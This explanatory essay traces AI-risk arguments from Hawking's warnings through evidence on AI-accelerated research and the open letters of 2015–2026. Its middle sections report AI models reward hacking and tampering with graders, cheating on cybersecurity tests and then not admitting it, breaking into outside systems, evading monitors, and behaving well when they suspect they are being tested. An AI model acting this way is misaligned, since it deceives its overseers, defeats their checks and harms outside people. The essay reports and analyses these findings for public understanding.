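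Hawking (2017) came closest to calling for a halt in an April 2017 video address to a technology conference in Beijing. He said that progress in AI was swift and "perhaps we should all stop for a moment". In the same sentence, he said that research should focus "not only on making AI more capable" but on its benefit to society. "Not only" implies that work on capability would continue. The passage closely follows the research letter of January 2015, which did not ask anyone to stop.

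The Chinese translation printed with the speech is stronger than the English. In it, Hawking says that scientific research should perhaps pause for a moment and shift its focus from AI's capabilities to its social benefits, and the words "not only" are left out. A Chinese reader could fairly take this as a call for a pause, while the English is closer to a request that researchers stop and think.

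Elsewhere in the speech, he said that existing methods, including reinforcement learning, were inadequate for controlling a superintelligence. He urged his audience to support international treaties and sign letters to governments, but did not say what the treaties should forbid. The investor Kai-Fu Lee then told him that people are harder to restrain than AI, and asked how to restrain the large internet companies. Hawking replied only about privacy, suggesting better encryption and a ban on using personal information. He did not propose a way to restrain companies racing one another to build more capable AI.

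### The genie and the missing sentence

The best evidence that Hawking did not want AI halted is an interview he gave to *WIRED* late in 2017. dryriver (2017), in *Stephen Hawking*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, quotes him as saying that the genie was out of the bottle and that "we need to move forward on artificial intelligence development" while being mindful of its very real dangers. He then said he feared that AI might replace humans altogether.

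Many readers never saw the middle of that quotation. *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* (Galeon), on the World Economic Forum's website, runs the genie and the fear of replacement together without the sentence between them. *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2017) leads with the prospect of robots replacing people completely. In the full quotation, Hawking says both that AI can't be put back and that people should continue to develop it, but without the missing sentence, the genie remark sounds like regret.

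A few days after Price's report, Hawking told the Web Summit in Lisbon that AI could be the best or worst event in the history of civilization. He added "We just don't know" and said he was optimistic (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*).

Hawking died in March 2018. His *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published that October, has a chapter on whether AI will outsmart people. According to the publisher's note, the book grew out of his personal archive of speeches, interviews and essays. It is therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind at the end of his life.

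People who cite Hawking in favor of a halt can point to how serious his warning was, but he did not ask for a halt. They might still argue that his position implies one. He thought it could take decades to learn how to make AI beneficial, and that this had to happen before anyone switched on a superhuman machine. If the machine would be ready first, its development would have to be delayed. Hawking never drew that conclusion in public, and he died before ChatGPT was released.

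### What AI researchers replied

Several people who worked on AI answered Hawking in December 2014, and most of them thought he was worrying too early. Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, welcomed the discussion but told the BBC to take talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". Ingram, writing for Imperial College London, listed the college's Murray Shanahan among the less pessimistic academics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in *Don’t fear artificial intelligence* that AI would not be humanity's first existential threat.

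Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". He conceded that nobody could know whether a more intelligent machine would help people, ignore them or destroy them. Hawking evidently read this, because in Beijing he listed the same three possibilities in almost the same words. He also mentioned the forecast that people would stay in charge, but said he was not so sure.

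*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued against Hawking that computers will never reproduce the whole human mind because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. It agreed with him that machines could threaten humanity, but argued that even stupid ones could do so if armies let them fire weapons on their own. The first argument misses the danger Hawking described on Reddit, since a machine could flood the anthill without being conscious or understanding what an ant is.

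The Conversation published a more sympathetic reply. It cited the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who warned in 1967 that machine intelligence might arrive suddenly and wanted many people to think about the problems beforehand. Hawking was asking for much the same thing.

Three weeks before the BBC interview, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He noted that a program could learn to label pictures of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner his company made, could find dirt but did not know that people existed. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. In WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016), he argued that Hawking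 and Elon Musk were wrong to fear robots.

Brooks was right about the machines of 2014, but he greatly underestimated how far learning from data would go. Today's language models can compare cats, dogs and salamanders at length. Because he focused on malevolence, he also did not address Hawking's later argument. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, similarly compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The fact that a danger is distant is a good reason not to panic, but it does little to justify delaying research that might take decades.

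Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a different objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the dystopian view confuses intelligence with autonomy. A machine can be very intelligent and still do only what someone asks of it, as a calculator does. But developers can build in autonomy if customers want it, so the distinction is reassuring only if developers choose not to.

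In 2016, Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking 193 fellows of the main professional association for AI when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

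The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Hawking's co-author Russell pointed out that this doesn't follow. The survey had not asked about threats. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore not a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. Dafoe and Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

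They cited an earlier survey by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which, unlike Etzioni's, asked about harm. More than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Most of the people Bostrom and Etzioni approached never answered, so neither survey is a reliable guide to the whole field. Etzioni replied that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and apologized for having quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

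### Whether it matters that he was a physicist

Marginal Revolution observed that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. Brooks made the same complaint in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2018), where he went through a list of people worried about AI that included Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and an MIT physicist. How much this counts against Hawking depends on which claim is in question.

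Physics bears on whether a machine could think better than a brain, but physicists disagree. Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on black holes, believed that mathematical insight is more than computation. When asked in Beijing about the human soul, Hawking disagreed with Penrose and cited computers' victories at chess and Go. The argument from physical law in the 2014 article was better, because those victories show only that computers can play two games extremely well.

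Hawking's training gave him no special insight into when such a machine would arrive, and he said so. On Reddit he advised people not to trust anyone who claimed to know. He admitted to Highfield that he had been too optimistic even about physics, where he had once expected a theory of everything by the end of the twentieth century. But AI researchers had little advantage over him in predicting when the machine would arrive. Brooks's own article cites an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's.

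Hawking's arguments about how a superintelligent machine would behave came from other people, chiefly Good, Omohundro and Russell. His fame brought those arguments a far larger audience, but neither his fame nor his lack of credentials in AI changed how strong they were. Anyone who dismissed the 2014 article because a cosmologist had signed it still had to answer Russell, who had also signed it and had taught a generation of students what AI was.

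Hawking told his Beijing audience that scientists bear a special responsibility for nuclear weapons because scientists invented them. By that reasoning, the people who build AI bear a special responsibility for it, though Hawking did not claim that scientists should decide what happens to it.

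## The argument behind the warnings, step by step

Good, Omohundro, Russell and Hawking each stressed a different part of one argument. It has four premises:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence.
2. Machines can speed up their own improvement.
3. Their goals may differ from ours.
4. People could then fail to correct them.

If all four premises are true, people who keep building more capable AI could permanently lose control of it. The premises don't establish how likely that is, because each is only about what can happen. The argument works even without self-improvement, since a machine that got better slowly might also become impossible to correct. Fast improvement makes the danger worse because it leaves people less time to notice and fix a mistake.

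### Machines that outthink people

In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors had to argue from physics that a machine could think better than a brain. There is now more direct evidence. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an unreleased version of Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for 167 years. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian account of Axios's reporting, describes the proof. AI has also outscored experts on some exams. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, models reached 93% in 2025, against 81.2% for human experts, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

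Skeptics reply that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI that does some things extremely well and fails badly at others. In early 2026, the software company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. On a single try, 42 recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. More importantly, R&D World reports that the best systems scored below 20% on a test of replicating astrophysics papers. On another research test, PaperArena, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* compares AI to the pocket calculator, which was much faster than any accountant at arithmetic but did not replace accountants.

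These are good reasons to doubt that a machine brilliant at mathematics must be brilliant at everything, but weaker reasons to feel safe. To be dangerous, a machine has to beat people at the things they would use to control it, such as computer security, but not at reading clocks, and programming is one of the areas where AI is strongest. The figures also describe models from 2025 and early 2026, which developers have since replaced with better ones. The unevenness matters most for the next step of the argument, because AI research includes a lot of the messy, open-ended work at which AI has been weak.

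### A model of self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion can be written as a short equation. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant c sets the initial speed, and p measures how strongly existing AI speeds up work on its successors. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. If p were zero, better AI would not help in making AI, and capability would rise by the same amount each year.

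Suppose that A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. Capability then grows as follows for three values of p:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |

The formulas behind the columns are (1 + t/4)², e^(t/2) and 1/(1 − t/4)², where t is the number of years. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and capability doubles about every 17 months. When p is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 20 months and the second about 28. When p is 1.5, the first four doublings take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 months. These intervals shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings fits into four years, and A grows without bound as t approaches 4. No real machine could do that, because something the equation omits, such as the supply of electricity, would limit growth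 long before then. But the equation shows how a modest change in p can make the difference between steady progress and explosive growth.

It also shows how hard it would be to tell which of these was happening. After a year, the three values are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to be confident of differences this small.

The best reason to expect a low p is that AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use chips and take time. Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the programming instantaneous, the project finishes in half the time, but further improvements in programming can't shorten it any more. The September 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* similarly says that, in the company's own laboratory, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take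 up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that compute may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Good ideas may also become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones.

A more capable AI might get around the shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call taste. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes taste as a multiplier on the efficiency of compute. Jaffe and Sherburn measured it in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of AI on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

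For experiments like those, a laboratory with Opus 5.5 could learn as much as one with 2.3 times as many chips and an expert in charge. This weakens the argument from scarce compute but doesn't defeat it, because eight tasks are a small sample and some questions about very large models can be answered only by training one.

### What happened inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' own records are the best evidence of how much AI has sped up AI research. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that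 serve models to users.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. People still supplied most of the important ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long, while others complained that agents lacked taste and produced "AI slop".

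METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress as a whole. It examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 of its key employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

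METR's estimate is more convincing than the impressions of Anthropic's employees, some of whom said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers little weight, because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that the details might show others how to go faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate progress, and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

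A doubled pace is good evidence that p is above zero, meaning that AI helps make better AI, but showing that p is above 1 would take several doublings, and the answer would depend on how capability is measured. Anthropic's index used to rise at a fairly steady rate, while other measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, grew exponentially over the same years. The same history would give a different p on each scale.

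Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue the opposite. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had implied. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers choose tasks that a computer can grade.

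Naam's evidence counts against forecasts of full automation in 2027, but it is compatible with METR's. An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save a lot of time if its failures are easy to discard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took a middle position in a letter to the prime minister on November 30. Inc. Russia reports that the institute expected AI to speed up AI research considerably, perhaps as early as 2027, but said that a shortage of chips or data, or AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results, might slow progress. The letter also says that Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Neither company had automated the whole process.

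### Goals that nobody intended

Hawking's anthill illustrates how a machine could do harm without malice if its goals differed from ours. The way developers train models makes such a mismatch likely. If a model can earn a high score in reinforcement learning by tampering with the program that grades it, training will reinforce the tampering, which researchers call reward hacking.

Anthropic ran into the problem in February 2026 and threw away three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. HotNews.ro reports that a later internal review found faults in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat and incorrectly set up tasks. Finished models also cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models a series of cybersecurity tests, with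 475 runs for each model, and all five cheated. Some looked up the answers online or probed the software grading them. When the researchers asked about it afterward, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems, including the cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). AISI then investigated whether a model in such a case had mistaken the real world for a simulation. Its researchers gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a summary of its own earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model went ahead as often as before, so better information was not enough to fix its behavior. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds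 Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model could agree that the action would be harmful and then take it anyway.

A skeptic can accept all this and still deny that the models have dangerous goals. The models were trying to finish tasks people gave them, and AISI did not think the ones that cheated on its tests were trying to deceive anyone. More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that cheating depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable it is. If that is right, developers can train models not to cheat.

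That is the most hopeful finding in this area, but AISI's study of Mythos 5 found that the model reasoned its way to convenient conclusions more often than less capable models from the same company. The two studies measured different behavior, so neither settles whether the problem grows with capability. The skeptic is right that cutting corners on a task is very different from having a lasting plan to take power. But "finish the task whatever the rules" is already a goal that differs from the user's, and by Omohundro's argument, that is enough to give a machine a reason to avoid anyone who might interrupt it.

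### Noticing in time

So far, people have been able to correct AI when it misbehaves. Anthropic noticed the problem with Mythos Preview and undid the training. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. The scientists warn that such corrections may stop working.

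To correct a problem, someone has to notice it while they can still do something about it. Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers use other AI models as monitors. A monitor can check an agent's actions and read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. That text has been unusually helpful because agents planning something forbidden often wrote down the plan.

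This advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reports AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Newer models more often solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They were also better at controlling what their reasoning showed when researchers asked them to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls the ability to track what agents are doing increasingly critical, because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

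These tests measure how well models can evade a monitor when told to, not whether they try to of their own accord. But the ability itself matters a great deal for safety. As long as a model can't hide its actions, developers don't need to know whether it would try. Once it can, they have to trust that it won't, which is much harder to test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models might know more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested, and behave well for that reason.

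Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, and they had access to Anthropic's internal report but no other internal data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

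A judgment that AI is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as those capabilities grow. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, suggests how soon that might happen. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

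The best answer is that AI can help with control too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If safety research speeds up as much as everything else, people might keep pace. The documented working time that OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment also rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to the company's November report.

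But safety research is harder to automate well, because it is often difficult to tell whether it has succeeded. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster, but a model that has become honest may look the same as one that has become better at seeming honest. AISI's letter warns that if AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. OpenAI itself wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

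### Two kinds of dissent

Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist to reject the warnings. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through large language models. He argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks a working model of the physical world and can't plan well. A growing number of researchers also consider language models a dead end, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

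LeCun also denies that a more intelligent machine would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not bring that desire. They saw no reason for engineers to build it in. LeCun would build guardrails into machines' objectives so that the machines could not pursue a goal in a harmful way.

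Language models have gone much further in mathematics and programming than LeCun's doubts led people to expect. He may still be right about robots and other machines that have to act in the physical world, but an AI that can do AI research on a computer would not need a body to be dangerous. His argument about dominance is a good answer to people who imagine machines with human ambitions, but not to Omohundro, who started from a machine with no ambition except its assigned goal. Guardrails would help if people could write them correctly, but people can be wrong when they think they have given a machine the right instructions, as Wiener's factory owner was.

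Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the warnings in a different way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a computer can verify and its results on open-ended ones, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what models can do. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

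Their chasm fits the evidence well. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, where success is fairly easy to recognize. If the gap persists, self-improvement could slow once only the open-ended work is left. *TasteVal* is some evidence against this, because AI did better than the experts at choosing experiments, which is a matter of judgment.

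The claim about organizations is convincing for hospitals, courts and most businesses, which adopt new technology slowly, but much less so for the AI companies. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. AI could therefore improve itself a great deal before the rest of the economy had adjusted to the previous generation of models. An agent also doesn't have to wait for a computer system's owner to adopt AI before breaking into the system. Resilience would still help, since a well-defended system is harder for any attacker to break into.

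### What the risk estimates can bear

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the most widely cited estimates of the danger. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when the question asked about this happening because people could not control the AI.

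That difference is a reason to be cautious about such numbers. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way at all. Different groups of respondents answered the two questions, and mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey is also mainly of historical interest now, because the respondents had not seen AI do much AI research.

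Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk when he gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, so his estimate is a forecast about models that do not exist yet. He knows far more about frontier models than most of the people in the survey. But nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and no one can check his estimate against past cases.

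Small disagreements about the premises also produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, will put the chance of all four at 41%. Someone who has read the same evidence but gives each premise 50% will put it at 6%. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction, because people might lose control of a machine that then left them alive.

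The estimates are evidence that many people who build AI do not consider the danger negligible. That is enough to justify spending money on prevention, since few people would board an airplane with a 5% chance of crashing. But the estimates can't show whether the true risk is 5% or 20%, and they are a poor basis for choosing between a slowdown and a halt, because that choice depends on how much each would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks a halt would cut the danger from 5% to 1% has more reason to want one than someone who thinks it would cut the danger from 10% to 9%.

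## Open letters and statements, 2015 to 2026

Between 2015 and 2026, scientists and AI company employees signed a series of public documents about AI, but their demands did not grow steadily stronger as they became more alarmed. No head of a leading AI company signed the October 2025 document, which came closest to calling for a halt. None of the documents signed by the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic required them to stop anything.

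| Document | What set it off | Who signed | What they asked, and of whom | Who would enforce it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico | AI researchers, Hawking, Musk | Researchers should study how to make AI safe and beneficial | Nobody | About $7 million in grants |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | GPT-4 and the race to surpass it | Bengio, Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others | Developers should stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Developers, or governments if they refused | No leading developer paused |
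| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The alarm that followed GPT-4 | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The world should make the risk a priority | Nobody | An international summit that November |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Companies' stated goal of building it | Hinton, Bengio and, by July 2026, some 71,000 others | A prohibition until two conditions are met, addressed to nobody by name | Not stated | No government adopted it |
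| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The prospect of automated AI research | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | The US government should support work on tools for slowing down | Not stated | A voluntary accord on other measures |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | AI agents that hacked outside organizations | 463 experts from 34 countries | Developers should isolate risky models, and governments should help set up an international body | The new body would set standards and record failures | No such body by early December |

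### Research first, then a pause

The research letter of January 2015 came out of a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before. Hawking signed it, as did LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award. The signatories asked AI researchers to do more work on making AI do what people want. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

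OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and its competitors were hurrying to catch up. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked for much more than the institute's previous famous letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.

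The request was narrower than many people assumed. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the organizers said they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. But they described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", while the letter's wording was "more powerful". These limits differ because a smaller model can be more powerful if it is trained better. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the compute used to train it, so outsiders could not have checked compliance with either limit.

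No leading developer paused. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Some signatories were building AI themselves. Kahn (2023) listed Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create a popular image generator, among the first 1,100 people to sign. Musk also signed, and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

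Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, interviewed early signatories about their reasons and published the results as *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of them thought AI was about to threaten humanity's existence. Many were more concerned about how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing, and many did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. They signed to draw attention to the race. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers and can't be taken to represent the tens of thousands who signed later, but the study is a good reason not to treat every signature as support for the letter's demand.

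The letter drew a sharp reply from people whose work it cited. Its first footnote referred to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which warned against mistaking a language model's fluent text for understanding. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered within days. They argued that the letter directed attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to require companies to disclose their training data and accept responsibility for what their products do.

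The complaint about existing harms made by critics of the six-month pause has held up better than their dismissal of future ones. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers without being told to, so worries about control are hard to call imaginary. But the pause would have done nothing for the workers who labeled training data, and it is reasonable to want rules for both problems.

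### The sentence that company heads would sign

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The campaign page *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction* reproduces the statement. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

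The sentence was easier to sign because it did not commit anyone to any action. Governments treat pandemics as a priority by funding laboratories and vaccines, and nuclear war as one by negotiating treaties but also by building more weapons. A company could sign it, train a larger model the next day, and say it was also working on safety.

The statement still had some value because it put the people building the technology on record as believing that it might kill everyone, which made the idea harder to dismiss as the worry of outsiders. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

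In September 2025, more than 200 people called for international "red lines" that AI must never cross, to be in force by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that 10 Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the three companies' chief executives did not. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* contrasts this with Altman's and Amodei's support for the one-sentence statement of 2023, and notes that the new document called for binding international rules. Such statements rarely set a deadline, and this one's makes it easy to judge. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had no such agreement in force. The signatories had also not specified what the red lines should be, so even a willing government would have had to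 draft them first.

### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton did not sign the pause letter of March 2023. He left Google that May so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. For decades he had assumed that machines were far from matching the brain and that making them more like brains would improve them. He came to think that digital models might already have a better way of learning. Developers can run many copies of a model on different data and combine the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what any of them has learned. People have to share knowledge through language, which is far slower.

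The campaign page quotes Hinton as saying that if one takes the existential risk seriously, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further". Like Hawking's remark about the genie, the quotation is cut short. In the talk, Hinton immediately added that it was naive to think anyone would stop. At that point he considered a halt desirable but impossible. In October 2025 he signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, so he had at least come to think a prohibition was worth asking for.

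Bengio acted earlier, signing the pause letter in March 2023, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. That July, he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, according to Tamindir's Turkish report *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı*.

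On October 8, 2026, Bengio addressed the companies' employees in an article titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that neither was acting responsibly. Asked why he had not tried to change things from within, he said that staying keeps the race going and that competition pushes companies to cut back on safety, according to Infobae's *Un inversor de Anthropic advirtió que la IA puede llevar a la extinción* (2026).

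Wiener's old worry about leaving the work to careless engineers is a reason for safety staff not to quit, since nobody careful would be left inside the company to notice when something goes wrong. But whether they should stay depends on what they can do there. A team that can delay a training run is worth having, while one whose findings never change a decision mostly makes the company look responsible.

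### A prohibition with two conditions

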